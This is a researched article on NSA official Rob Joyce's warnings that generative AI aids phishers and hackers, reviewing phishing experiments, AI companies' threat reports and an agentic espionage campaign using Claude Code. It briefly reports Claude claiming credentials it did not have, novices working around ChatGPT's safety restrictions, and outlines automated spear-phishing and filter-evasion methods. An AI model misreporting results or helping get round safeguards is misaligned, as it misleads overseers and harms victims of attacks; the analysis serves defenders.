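# Rob Joyce's warnings that generative AI makes hackers and phishers more effective

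## Who Rob Joyce is and when he gave the warnings

From 2021 until the end of March 2024, Rob Joyce was director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that gathers intelligence from foreign communications and computer networks. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and Joyce discussed how hackers would use such tools in five public appearances between April 2023 and March 2024. He said that generative AI, meaning software that produces text, code, images or sound on request, makes hackers' messages to their victims more believable and lets less skilled people carry out hacking operations they could not have managed alone. He also said that criminals and foreign governments were already using it, and that it helps network defenders too, who he thought had the advantage in the near term.

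### His career and his office

Joyce joined the NSA as an engineer straight from college and stayed for more than 34 years. According to a biography published by The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, he was deputy head of the directorate that protected the government's most sensitive systems, and then from 2013 to 2017 he ran Tailored Access Operations, the unit that breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. According to the NSA's announcement of his retirement, he was White House cybersecurity coordinator from March 2017 to May 2018 and, for part of that time, acting homeland security adviser. He then served as the agency's representative in London before he led its Cybersecurity Directorate. His time at the hacking unit matters most here because he had managed the kind of work he was talking about when he said that a tool would speed up a hacking operation.

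NSA's *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024) describes the directorate's mission as preventing and eradicating threats to the Defense Department, its suppliers, and "national security systems", which carry classified information or are used in war. The separate Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency protects civilian departments and the country's critical infrastructure.

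In April 2023, Joyce explained to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, why the NSA speaks publicly. Private companies own and run most of the networks that foreign hackers attack. Intelligence about an attack is of little use until someone at those companies acts on it, and most of the people who could act have no security clearance. So his office removes anything that would reveal how the NSA got the information and shares the rest. In the transcript, *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, he said about 300 companies regularly exchanged information with his analysts, compared with some 300,000 that supply the Pentagon. He planned to reach the rest through the largest firms. Public advice, such as the phishing guidance the NSA and its partners issued in October 2023, also helps.

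### Phishing, language models and nation-state hackers

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, or into opening a harmful link or file. Break-ins often start this way, so NSA's *How to Protect Against Evolving Phishing Attacks* (2023) presented its advice as a way of stopping an attack "at phase one". Most phishing goes out in bulk, but spear phishing targets one chosen person and uses facts about them. Joyce told the CSIS audience that someone who did a little research and tried several times would eventually get even him, the NSA's cybersecurity director, to click. He concluded that organisations should build networks that survive a click, since training alone will never prevent every one.

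ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI that writes text and code. Its makers train it on enormous quantities of writing until it can fluently continue almost any passage. Joyce remarked at CSIS that these models "hallucinate", or state things that are false. He saw this as an obstacle for the NSA, which has to give presidents and soldiers accurate information, though it is much less of an obstacle for scammers. The issue was pressing in the spring of 2023 because ChatGPT had spread so fast. Demarest (2023), who covered the CSIS talk for the defence news site C4ISRNET, noted that it had passed a million users within a week of its launch and was thought to be the fastest-growing application in history.

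A nation-state hacker works for a government or on its orders. Joyce named Iran, North Korea, Russia and China as the big four. These hackers are hard to distinguish from ordinary criminals. Joyce said some government hackers use their official tools for private crime at night, and some Russian government operations pose as the work of patriotic volunteers. When the host at CSIS asked how hacking divides between states, proxies and criminals, he said he could not give a number. His later statements that "criminal and nation-state" hackers were using AI therefore cover two overlapping groups.

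### Five appearances

Joyce spoke at two events in Washington on 11 April 2023. One was the Government Summit of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, which CrowdStrike (2023) had announced for the Marriott Marquis hotel. The other was the conversation at CSIS, scheduled for 11:30 a.m. The summit speech probably came first, because the CSIS host, James Lewis, introduced Joyce as coming from "a bigger venue". At the summit, The CyberWire reported, Joyce said that AI tools would increase the pace of the threat but not generate it, and that his office would spend the next year looking for tools that favour defenders.

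At CSIS, Joyce discussed generative AI for a few minutes of an hour that also covered Ukraine, TikTok and mobile networks. Lewis brought up phishing, and Joyce agreed that ChatGPT would improve it. He said AI would not automate every attack within the next year, and that nobody could give it a piece of software and have it find all the zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about. But he said it would make "the hackers that use AI much more effective", and that they would outperform those who did not use it.

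Two weeks later, on 26 April, he gave a keynote at the RSA Conference, a week-long security industry gathering in San Francisco. NSA (2023) listed it as a fifty-minute talk titled "State of the Hacks: NSA's Perspective". AI was one of several topics, though Joyce observed that nobody could walk around the conference without talking about it. He added some technical detail to his Washington remarks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he expected attackers to use AI to rewrite malicious code so that defenders' scanners would not recognize it, and that he worried people would tamper with AI models that others relied on.

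Joyce next gave a warning on 9 January 2024, at the International Conference on Cyber Security at Fordham University in New York, where he talked about less capable people using AI to guide operations they could not otherwise have carried out. Law enforcement officials also spoke there, and Reuters' *AI advances risk facilitating cyber crime, top US officials say* (2024) reported his remarks alongside a general concern that AI reduces the technical knowledge needed for hacking, scams and money laundering.

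Joyce gave the last of the warnings at a briefing at NSA headquarters in Maryland in March 2024, two weeks before he retired. McLaughlin (2024), in *NSA seeks Chinese hackers who have burrowed into American critical infrastructure*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described a small group of journalists in a conference room. The date was almost certainly Friday 15 March, because Government Executive's *U.S. still finding victims of advanced China-linked hacking campaign, NSA official says* (2024) reports that he spoke on a Friday, and IT Brew's *NSA says US still finding victims of Volt Typhoon’s espionage campaign* (2024) cites coverage from Monday 18 March.

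The main topic that day was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign against US infrastructure that Microsoft and the US government had made public in May 2023. Its hackers log in with stolen credentials and use little or no malicious software, so antivirus programs have little or nothing to detect. Joyce said that AI had helped to find some of them. The method is anomaly detection, in which software learns a network's normal activity and flags departures from it. This is a different use of AI from a chatbot that writes emails, but Joyce often called both "AI".

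### From forecast to report

At the RSA Conference, Joyce mostly made predictions. He said hackers working for states and criminal groups were only starting to experiment with ChatGPT. He told the audience to "buckle up" and said he expected that in a year "we'll have a bunch of examples of where it's been weaponized" and where it had succeeded.

By January 2024, Joyce was saying that hackers were already using generative AI. NBC News reported in *NSA official warns of hackers using AI to perfect their English* that, according to Joyce, the NSA had seen both criminals and foreign intelligence operators on chatbot platforms, with subscriptions to the well-known services. Two months later, he told reporters at NSA headquarters that "we're seeing more promise than impact at this point", according to The Cipher Brief.

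Joyce's March remark can be consistent with his January one, because hackers can use AI without becoming more effective. A hacker who pays for a chatbot and polishes emails with it is using AI, even if no additional victims fall for them. At Fordham, Joyce mostly kept use and effect separate. He said hackers were already producing better English, but his larger claim, that AI is "going to make those that use AI more effective and more dangerous", was a prediction. Microsoft had just published a study of how state hackers used LLMs, which also fits this distinction. SC Media summed up its findings as basic dabbling in research, translation and social engineering, which means manipulating people into granting access.

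Joyce may have been thinking mainly of political deception when he made the March remark, since he had just been talking about the coming US election and a recent New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. The Cipher Brief read the remark more broadly, as a caution against hype about AI threats while attackers were still learning how the tools work. The broader reading seems more likely, but the published quotation is too short to be sure.

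On the broad reading, the remark counts somewhat against the prediction he had made at RSA, since nearly eleven of the twelve months had passed. The only specific case of hostile AI in The Cipher Brief's report on the briefing is the New Hampshire call, which was a trick played on voters and involved no break-in. By Joyce's own account, then, hackers had adopted the tools about as quickly as he expected but were succeeding with them more slowly.

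### How much weight the remarks can bear

Joyce spoke as an official, and his warnings rested partly on secret intelligence. The published accounts of the five appearances don't identify any victim of an AI-assisted hack, count cases or measure how much more effective anyone had become. The NSA can be far more specific. Its May 2023 advisory on Volt Typhoon described the intrusions, and eleven large internet and telecommunications companies added their names to it, as Joyce (2024) later told a House subcommittee in *Testimony by Rob Joyce*. Secrecy is a plausible reason his remarks about hackers and chatbots lacked such detail, since naming an operator who used a particular service might reveal how the agency was watching, but outsiders have no way to check his claims.

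As head of this office, Joyce was unusually well placed to know whether foreign operators had begun to use chatbots, but he offered no measurements of how much the chatbots helped them. At CSIS and again at the March briefing, he also pressed for Congress to renew Section 702, a surveillance law that he called vital to the NSA's work against hackers. This gave him some reason to stress threats. "More promise than impact" is therefore one of his more credible statements, because it played down a danger he had been warning about for a year.

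CSIS published a transcript, but much of what circulates from the other events is what journalists selected, and their accounts of the Fordham talk differ. NBC News led with hackers perfecting their English. ITPro's *NSA: Benefits of generative AI in cyber security will outweigh the bad* presented the same talk as good news for defenders. TechRadar's *AI is helping China-backed hackers* reported Joyce as saying that AI was helping Chinese groups get past firewalls. But Fordham University, which hosted the talk, reported that he cited the Chinese intrusions as an example of what machine learning helps the NSA detect, and did not attribute to him any claim that AI had helped the intruders get in. TechRadar may have combined two parts of the talk.

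### After the NSA

Joyce retired from government on 31 March 2024 and went into business as an adviser. By 15 May, the House Oversight Committee (2024) listed him as owner of a consultancy, Joyce Cyber LLC. On 28 May, OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that he was advising it on security. Sandfly Security (2024), which sells security software for Linux, announced in July that he was joining its advisory board. Corelight (2024) followed in October. It sells tools that detect intruders on networks, a form of defence close to the one he had praised while in office. Axios (2025) reported that in January 2025 he became a venture partner at DataTribe, a Maryland firm that invests in about three young cybersecurity companies a year. Aspen Security Forum's *Rob Joyce*, a speaker's biography, also lists advisory work for Microsoft and the accounting firm PwC, and a place on OpenAI's Safety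 and Security Committee.

These interests could bias him in different directions. Security companies sell more when their customers fear hackers with AI, and the Joyce Cyber website offers boards and investors advice on "emerging offensive AI capabilities". OpenAI has little to gain from being known as a supplier to hackers. The announcements all came after he had left the NSA, so they are a weak reason to doubt what he said in 2023 and early 2024, but a better reason to treat his many later statements with care. Joyce's blog lists articles, talks and interviews into July 2026, and an April 2026 entry includes the line "AI Vulnerability Discovery is Real, and it is Here!"

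## The claim that AI makes phishing emails more believable

At CSIS in April 2023, Joyce said that foreign hackers would use ChatGPT to write "native language English text" for phishing emails, longer exchanges with victims, and the invented back stories that make a stranger seem genuine. Two weeks later, at the RSA Conference, he described a Russian-speaking hacker with poor English whose email to a company's employees would now pass "the sniff test". According to Cybersecurity Dive, he thought AI was already making phishing more effective, but that most of its other benefits to attackers were still to come.

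Joyce said at Fordham in January 2024 that AI was improving the English used in both phishing and "malign influence", meaning covert propaganda. The same day, NBC News tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard and easily persuaded both to write convincing phishing emails.

After he left the NSA, Joyce began to talk less about grammar than about how well a message fits its reader and how many such messages a hacker can send. In a 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI*, he called AI-written emails "contextually accurate" and said that AI could improve spear phishing by forging a chain of earlier emails. In April 2025 he told Jessica Lyons, a reporter for the technology news site The Register, that he had watched one campaign in which "each and every email sent was individualized".

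### From better English to more victims

Joyce originally argued that bad English used to give phishing emails away. Now that anyone can use an LLM to write good English, readers lose that warning sign and more of them click. He later added that AI can tailor messages to many readers at once. Better language, better tailoring and faster writing are separate gains, and they help different hackers. A government hacker who already writes fluent English gains nothing from better language, but might still save a lot of time.

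Phishing experiments count clicks, so they can't test Joyce's point about propaganda. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) charts rapid growth since 2023 in the AI-made material it attributes to state groups. This is evidence that the groups use AI, but not that anyone believed the material.

### The experiment behind the 54% figure

In 2023, human experts still clearly beat the models at writing phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which ordinary phishing emails drew clicks from 19% to 28% of recipients and GPT's emails from 30% to 44%. Emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, an expert set of rules for making a message credible and relevant, drew clicks from 69% to 79%.

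A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that fully automated AI emails got the same click rate as human experts' emails. Their tool searched the web for each target, compiled a profile and sent an email based on it. They randomly assigned 101 volunteers, recruited around universities, to four groups of about 25. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of their group to click, while the fully automated emails and the experts' emails each got 54%. Letting a person correct the AI's work raised the rate only to 56%.

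The tie between the AI and the human experts is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts wrote one email for everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. In a group of 25, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 72%. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be chance, but the control email was a weak comparison. It was spam from the researchers' inboxes, which they had reworded until mail filters let it through. The volunteers had also told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to look up, and they were expecting marketing emails tailored to them.

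Microsoft gives a 54% click-through rate for AI-automated phishing in its 2025 report and calls it a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* lists the report's other figures, 12% for conventional phishing and profits up to 50 times higher. Heiding and colleagues had published all three numbers the year before, so Microsoft almost certainly took them from this experiment and not from attacks on its own customers. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), covers the same 101 people. The 54% in all three publications is therefore a single result, based on thirteen or fourteen clicks.

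### A trial on 7,741 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger test at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They built it into the university's regular phishing exercise, so its 7,741 employees took part without volunteering. People and LLMs each wrote both generic and personalised emails, which makes it possible to separate good prose from personal detail. These are the shares of recipients who clicked:

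| | Written by a person | Written by an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Same email to everyone | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Email fitted to each reader | 24.2% | 10.0% |

The LLM did no better than a person on language alone. Bethany and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, found much the same in a large organisation with phishing emails that seemed to come from a colleague. In one comparison, 12.7% of recipients of LLM-written emails clicked and 5.1% entered data, and the overall rates for human-written emails were similar.

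Neither result refutes Joyce, because these human authors wrote competently and his Russian-speaking hacker did not. An LLM lets such a hacker send a competent email instead of a clumsy one, and a comparison with competent writers can't measure that improvement. His premise about bad English is plausible but largely untested. Bad English is also only one of several warning signs. When Heiding and colleagues asked their volunteers in 2024 what had seemed suspicious, the most common answer was the sender, which better prose doesn't fix.

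Personal detail made a larger difference. The LLM's personalised emails drew 330 clicks from 3,310 people, more than twice the rate of either generic email. That ratio probably overstates the effect of personalisation, partly because only employees with some public information online received personalised emails. When small control groups of such employees received the generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked. The topic of an email also affects how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing field experiments, describes one that tested eight conditions on 7,225 students. A threat about course registration got 37.3% to click, against an average of 13.3%. The generic emails at Braunschweig were a password reset and a survey invitation, and a better-chosen topic might have narrowed the gap.

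Employees with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on the LLM's personalised emails. Czybik and colleagues found that when the model had a lot of material, it strayed from the details as it paraphrased them, which made the emails vaguer. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails based on facts the workers had supplied about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of detail, from the employer's name alone up to a coworker and a shared project. Each step up raised the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28%, roughly doubling the odds from the bottom level to the top. Wrong or vague details had the opposite effect and made people suspicious. The workers knew that the emails were fake, so the study is better evidence about what seems believable than about how many people would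 click at work.

The human author's lead in personalised emails is based on 24 clicks from 99 people, so its size is uncertain, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it. It also reflects Czybik and colleagues' use of models small enough to run on a single graphics card. In a side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets, and a hacker in late 2026 has far stronger models to choose from. The employees had also received training and a warning that an exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates, but the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through.

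### Cost and filters

The Braunschweig numbers support the objection that skilled people could already write lures at least as good as an LLM's. For a spy agency with one valuable target, that may be enough to dismiss Joyce's warning, but the objection leaves out the time and money each email takes. The human author, a senior researcher who specialises in phishing, spent seven minutes on each target and nearly twelve hours on all 100, or about half an hour per click. The automated process cost around three cents per email, or some 30 cents per click. Heiding and colleagues had found a similar contrast in 2024, with about four cents per automated email against 34 minutes by hand.

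At seven minutes each, writing to all 3,310 employees by hand would have taken about 386 hours, and few criminals would have put that much work into one university. The LLM did it in about two days on one machine. Its emails were less than half as successful as the expert's, but much more successful than bulk phishing, which is the realistic alternative at that scale. So for many hackers, the main gain is that they now have time to personalise their emails.

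Joyce pointed out in 2025 that individually written emails are also harder to filter. Once enough people report a bulk phishing email, a filter can block every other message with the same text or link. Mail programs blocked the first control emails sent by Heiding and colleagues because they contained text or links that someone had already reported. If an LLM writes every email afresh, filters have no shared wording to match. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it.

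Phishing emails with varied wording can still have other features in common. The Braunschweig emails came from a limited set of sender names, and Czybik and colleagues noted that a filter could have caught them by those names. To avoid this, a hacker has to vary the addresses and links as well as the words. LLMs can also check emails for suspicious intent instead of repetition. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is too few to show that such a filter would not flag ordinary business mail.

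These experiments test what hackers could do, but they don't measure how much of the malicious email in circulation was written by an LLM. Joyce described only one individualised campaign, and he gave no date, victim or number of clicks.

### Scammers who write implausibly on purpose

Some scammers may not want a more believable email. Cormac Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), argued that attackers have a problem with false positives, people they attack but get nothing from. The first email costs almost nothing to send. *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a post about the paper on the statistics blog StatsChat, explains that the largest cost is dealing with the people who reply, some of whom later see through the story and never pay. An absurd email about West African riches puts those people off at the start, so mostly gullible people reply.

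Suppose each reply takes $20 worth of the scammer's time and each victim pays $1,000. The scam makes money only if more than one replier in 50 pays. A polished email attracts more replies, but many come from people who will drop out, so the share who pay may fall below one in 50. Better English could therefore reduce this kind of scammer's profits.

Herley's argument depends on a long, laborious conversation between the first email and the payment. Stealing a password requires no such conversation. The argument also does not fit espionage, where the hacker wants the access of a particular person, who may well be sceptical, and an implausible email would lose that target. LLMs may also weaken the argument for the scams it does describe. If a chatbot can carry on the conversation, a reply that leads nowhere takes very little of the scammer's time, so the scammer has less reason to discourage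 it.

### When one click is enough

A more believable email can help a hacker who needs many people to click more than it helps one who needs only a single click. For example, if a company has 100 employees who each independently have a 3% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Doubling each employee's chance to 6% doubles the expected number of clicks from three to six, but raises the chance of at least one click only to 99.8%.

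If a hacker targets one person and each attempt has a 10% chance of working, five attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If AI raised the chance per attempt to 50%, the figure would be 97%. Both figures are probably too high because real attempts are not independent. A target who spots the first email will be warier of the next and may warn colleagues. The figures still suggest that believability matters most in spear phishing and against small organisations, and much less against a large company, where the hacker only has to fool one of many employees.

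Joyce admitted at CSIS that even he would eventually click on a phishing email. His advice to plan for such clicks does not depend on which experiment one trusts. The least successful email at Braunschweig, a survey invitation written by an LLM, still drew 65 clicks from employees who knew that an exercise was coming.

This means limiting what a hacker can do with one stolen account. Czybik and colleagues recommend dividing the network into segments, so that an intruder on one machine cannot easily reach the others, and giving each account only the access its owner needs. They also recommend monitoring that can isolate an affected machine quickly. These measures also help against attacks that don't start with email, which is useful because Microsoft reports that ransomware gangs are moving from phishing to phone calls and fake technical support.

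The most effective measure is probably multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft says this blocks over 99% of attempts to log in with stolen credentials. But Tycoon2FA, a criminal subscription service, got around ordinary versions by intercepting victims' passwords as they logged in, along with the session tokens that keep a user logged in afterwards. At its peak, according to Microsoft, it accounted for roughly 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked each month. Microsoft therefore recommends "phishing-resistant" authentication, which ties the login to the genuine site's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use to log in even if an employee believes the email and clicks.

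## Which hackers gain: novices, criminals and states

Fordham University quoted Joyce as saying at a January 2024 talk there that "less capable people" were starting to use AI to guide their hacking, which made them better at its technical side. Reuters paraphrased this as people carrying out operations they could not otherwise have managed. That is a stronger claim, because people can also get better at things they could already do. In the same talk, Joyce said that AI "isn't the super tool that can make someone who's incompetent actually capable", which is hard to reconcile with his remark about less capable people.

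Journalists disagreed about whom Joyce meant by "someone who's incompetent". ITPro presented the sentence as a caution to defenders who might expect AI to solve their problems. TechRadar took it to be about criminals, which is almost certainly right. In the same sentence, Joyce predicted that AI would make its users "more effective and more dangerous", an odd description of defenders. Reuters placed those words directly after his remarks on hackers and before his remarks on the authorities' own use of AI. At CSIS nine months earlier, he had made the same two points explicitly about hackers, saying that AI would improve them but not soon replace them.

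ITPro's reading is understandable, since Joyce thought AI would help defenders in the same way. Red Sky Alliance's *AI helps catch Chinese Hackers* (2024), a security firm's repost of a story from the news site CyberScoop, quotes him as saying at Fordham that "on both sides, people that use AI/ML will do better" (ML is machine learning). TechRadar's version is also flawed. It says Joyce denied that AI can turn someone with no experience into a "cybercriminal mastermind", but his word was "capable", a lower standard, and a great deal of crime doesn't require exceptional skill.

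### Novices, middling hackers and experts

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the tools they had before. Hackers could get uplift in at least three ways. Novices who cannot hack might become able to. Middling hackers, who know the basics but get stuck, might finish harder operations. Experts might do their current work faster.

These possibilities call for different responses. *Hacking with AI*, a paper from DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, argues that more capable experts mainly threaten sensitive systems that foreign governments want to spy on. If AI creates many new hackers, the problem is the number of attacks, including clumsy ones, that ordinary businesses would face.

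Joyce believed AI would make middling hackers better and experts faster, but he doubted it would make complete novices capable. In April 2025 he told Lyons that he did not worry about a "big red easy button" for the "script kiddie", hackers' slang for someone who runs other people's tools without understanding them. He expected AI to automate what "good attackers" do, so they could do more of it.

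This view makes sense of the Fordham remarks, even in Reuters' stronger paraphrase. A hack takes several steps, and failing at one can ruin the whole operation. Suppose a hack has ten steps that must all succeed. A middling hacker who manages each step 80% of the time completes the operation 11% of the time, and if AI raises the rate per step to 90%, that becomes 35%. An expert who goes from 95% to 98% per step rises from 60% to 82%. A beginner who goes from 20% to 50% improves more per step than either of them but still completes only about one operation in a thousand.

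Real hackers can retry a step that fails, so these figures are too low. But they do show how AI could let "less capable people" finish operations they used to fail at, while doing little for the incompetent. Joyce's distinction would no longer hold if AI alone could manage every step 90% of the time. The beginner would then do as well as the middling hacker, because neither would need to contribute anything.

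### What the AI companies saw

"We already see criminal and nation-state elements utilizing AI," Joyce said at Fordham, according to NBC News. The first public check on his claim came five weeks later, on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI said they had shut down accounts belonging to five state hacking groups. A Russian military intelligence group had researched satellites and radar. A North Korean group had looked up experts on its country and drafted text that it probably meant for spear phishing. An Iranian group linked to the Revolutionary Guards had written phishing emails and asked for help with code. Two Chinese groups had used the models for research, translation and programming.

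The companies confirmed that states were using the tools, and they supplied the names and tasks that Joyce had left out. They did not show that anyone had become much more dangerous. OpenAI judged that GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave hackers only limited help beyond what existing tools offered. Bajak (2024) quoted Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, who saw perhaps no immediately obvious threat but thought LLMs would become "one of the most powerful weapons" of every state's military. Another expert, Gary McGraw, complained that Microsoft was selling defences against a problem it was helping to create. His complaint is a reason to read the companies' threat reports with some care, though in this case they had played the danger down.

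Reports from 2025 mostly described AI helping hackers work faster. In January, Google said that state groups, especially Iranian ones, were using its Gemini models to save time on research, translation and coding, but had not gained new abilities. In October, OpenAI said much the same about the groups it had banned, which were adding AI to old methods to speed up their work. In November, Google reported that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukrainian organisations, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*.

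The clearest early evidence about criminals came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In August 2025 it described one criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. So Joyce was right about both groups, at least by then. But a company sees only the misuse it catches on its own service, so these reports can't show how common such use is.

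### The Chinese campaign of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign by hackers it believed, with high confidence, were working for the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, an AI agent, which is an LLM that uses tools to carry out a series of steps with little human direction. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, they targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into "a handful". Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, from scouting the targets to judging the value of the stolen data.

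The attack still depended on people, who supervised it and had built the system that directed Claude. Axios therefore overstated the automation when it reported this as the first documented "fully automated" attack. If the people's 10 to 20% share of the work took 10 to 20% of the time a fully human operation would have needed, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations.

The real gain was probably smaller, because someone has to check Claude's reports, and outside researchers pointed out that it had reported data and credentials it did not have. If the checking took another tenth of the original time, the gain would fall to about three to five times. Other critics noted that AI writes poor malicious software, and some said that Anthropic should have published more detail for defenders to act on. Just Security replied that the speed was new, with thousands of requests at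 the peak and several operations every second. But a request is only an attempt, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of the 30 organisations a human team would have broken into in the same time.

Joyce sided with those who took the campaign seriously. He discussed it at the RSAC conference in March 2026, and Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), a post on his own website, reports his verdict as "it worked". He was struck that machines can keep reading code until they find a flaw. He advises OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, so he had no obvious commercial reason to vouch for the report, although his consultancy sells advice on this kind of threat.

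"It worked" is fair if it means that the hackers broke into several organisations with an AI agent doing most of the work. Two years earlier, Joyce had still seen "more promise than impact", and this campaign was an example of impact. On the question of skill, though, it is evidence only that AI makes experts faster, because the hackers were professionals who could build a system around Claude and tell when its results were wrong. Just Security argues that "any resourceful adversary" could do something similar because the tools Claude ran were freely available and fairly simple, but such an adversary would still be considerably more capable than a script kiddie.

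### People with little skill

In June 2023, two months after Joyce's first warnings, DFRLab ran a small experiment in which four people spent a week on online hacking games, using either ChatGPT or Google Search. Players of these games work through increasingly difficult levels by finding hidden files or accessing protected information on a website. Three of the participants had never written code, and the fourth had three years of coding experience. ChatGPT helped the novices produce working code and commands faster, but they were poor at noticing when its answers were false. Its safety restrictions also hindered them, though even the novices found workarounds.

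Four people are too few to measure anything reliably, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT is long out of date. The experiment is still useful because it shows why the novices fell short. They could not catch the model's mistakes, so their disadvantage should shrink as models make fewer mistakes or get better at catching their own.

Some later cases suggest that this has begun to happen. The same August 2025 report described a person who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have made the software work without Claude. This is close to what Joyce had said AI would not do, because Claude enabled someone to do technical work that was beyond them. The seller did know what criminals wanted to buy and where to sell it, so "incompetent" may be too strong.

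In February 2026, Amazon reported a broader operation in which Russian-speaking criminals with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. They tended to give up on well-defended targets and look for easier ones. AI let them operate on a scale that used to require a larger or more skilled team, but it did not make them good enough to beat strong defences. This fits Joyce's picture of middling hackers well. It also shows that such hackers can do a lot of damage without becoming experts, as long as enough organisations are badly defended.

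A few striking cases can't show how much AI has raised the total number of attacks. At the Fordham conference, James Smith, head of the FBI's New York office, said the bureau was already seeing more intrusions because AI had lowered technical barriers. Smith went further than Joyce, who had described the trend as something "we're starting to see". Reuters' account of Smith's remarks gives no figures, and intrusions can increase for many other reasons.

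### Ability without skill

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026) that computers have separated the ability to attack from the skill it used to require. In 1998 members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. To the extent that was true, it depended on their knowledge. Later, script kiddies could cause trouble with borrowed tools and little knowledge. Schneier thinks AI is widening this gap dramatically, because most current models can carry out attacks with minimal prompting, though he grants that they all do better when skilled people use them.

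He also argues that few doctors poison people and few engineers blow up bridges, though they know how, partly because their long training instils professional ethics. Someone who gets the ability from a machine skips that training. The comparison is weaker for hacking, because many hackers learned their skills outside any profession, some of them in order to commit crimes. Official training doesn't always prevent crime either, as shown by the moonlighting government hackers Joyce describes.

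The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) seems to contradict Schneier. The fifty experts at its roundtable broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state hackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws. One participant said that bad actors make plenty of money without AI and have little reason to replace methods that work.

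The disagreement is partly due to timing. The federation published the report in January 2026, but the roundtable took place in July 2025, four months before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign and a year before Schneier's essay. The roundtable also described what attackers had done, while Schneier described what the tools now allow. The explanation for slow adoption applies mainly to hackers who already have a profitable method. People without skills have no such method, so AI may attract newcomers faster than it changes the habits of established criminals. If so, a study of known groups could easily miss the effect Schneier fears.

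The number of script kiddies matters because many organisations have weak defences and have not been attacked yet. DFRLab made this point when it noted little sign that hackers have used up the existing vulnerabilities. An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog objected that the number makes no difference, because a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all. That may be true for a single well-run network.

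Schneier overstates how widely the strongest tools are available. He writes that small open-source models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, are "just as good" as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, especially in groups. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), published three weeks later, experts expected such models to need months to match what OpenAI's models had just done. That delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but it weakens his argument only until the open-source models catch up.

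His essay responded to a warning by the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, apparently about the same statement, Regan (2026) reported that AI able to overwhelm government and business defences was only months away. Schneier found the agencies more measured than the headlines. He quoted their warning about planning, that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years".

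### Whether AI would replace hackers

Joyce told CSIS in April 2023 that AI would "certainly not" replace hackers "in the near term". He did not define the near term, but he had just described what ChatGPT would not do "in the next year". He was right over that period. In early 2024, DFRLab still found no evidence that an LLM could complete several phases of an attack without human help.

The forecast has quickly become dated. In April 2025, AI teams entered a hacking contest in which competitors solve puzzles to capture hidden "flags". Lyons reported that the best AI team captured 19 of 20 flags and came 20th out of 403 teams. That July, participants in the federation's roundtable heard that leading agents could complete software tasks lasting about an hour only half the time, which would make a long operation unreliable. By November, Claude was doing most of the work in the Chinese campaign.

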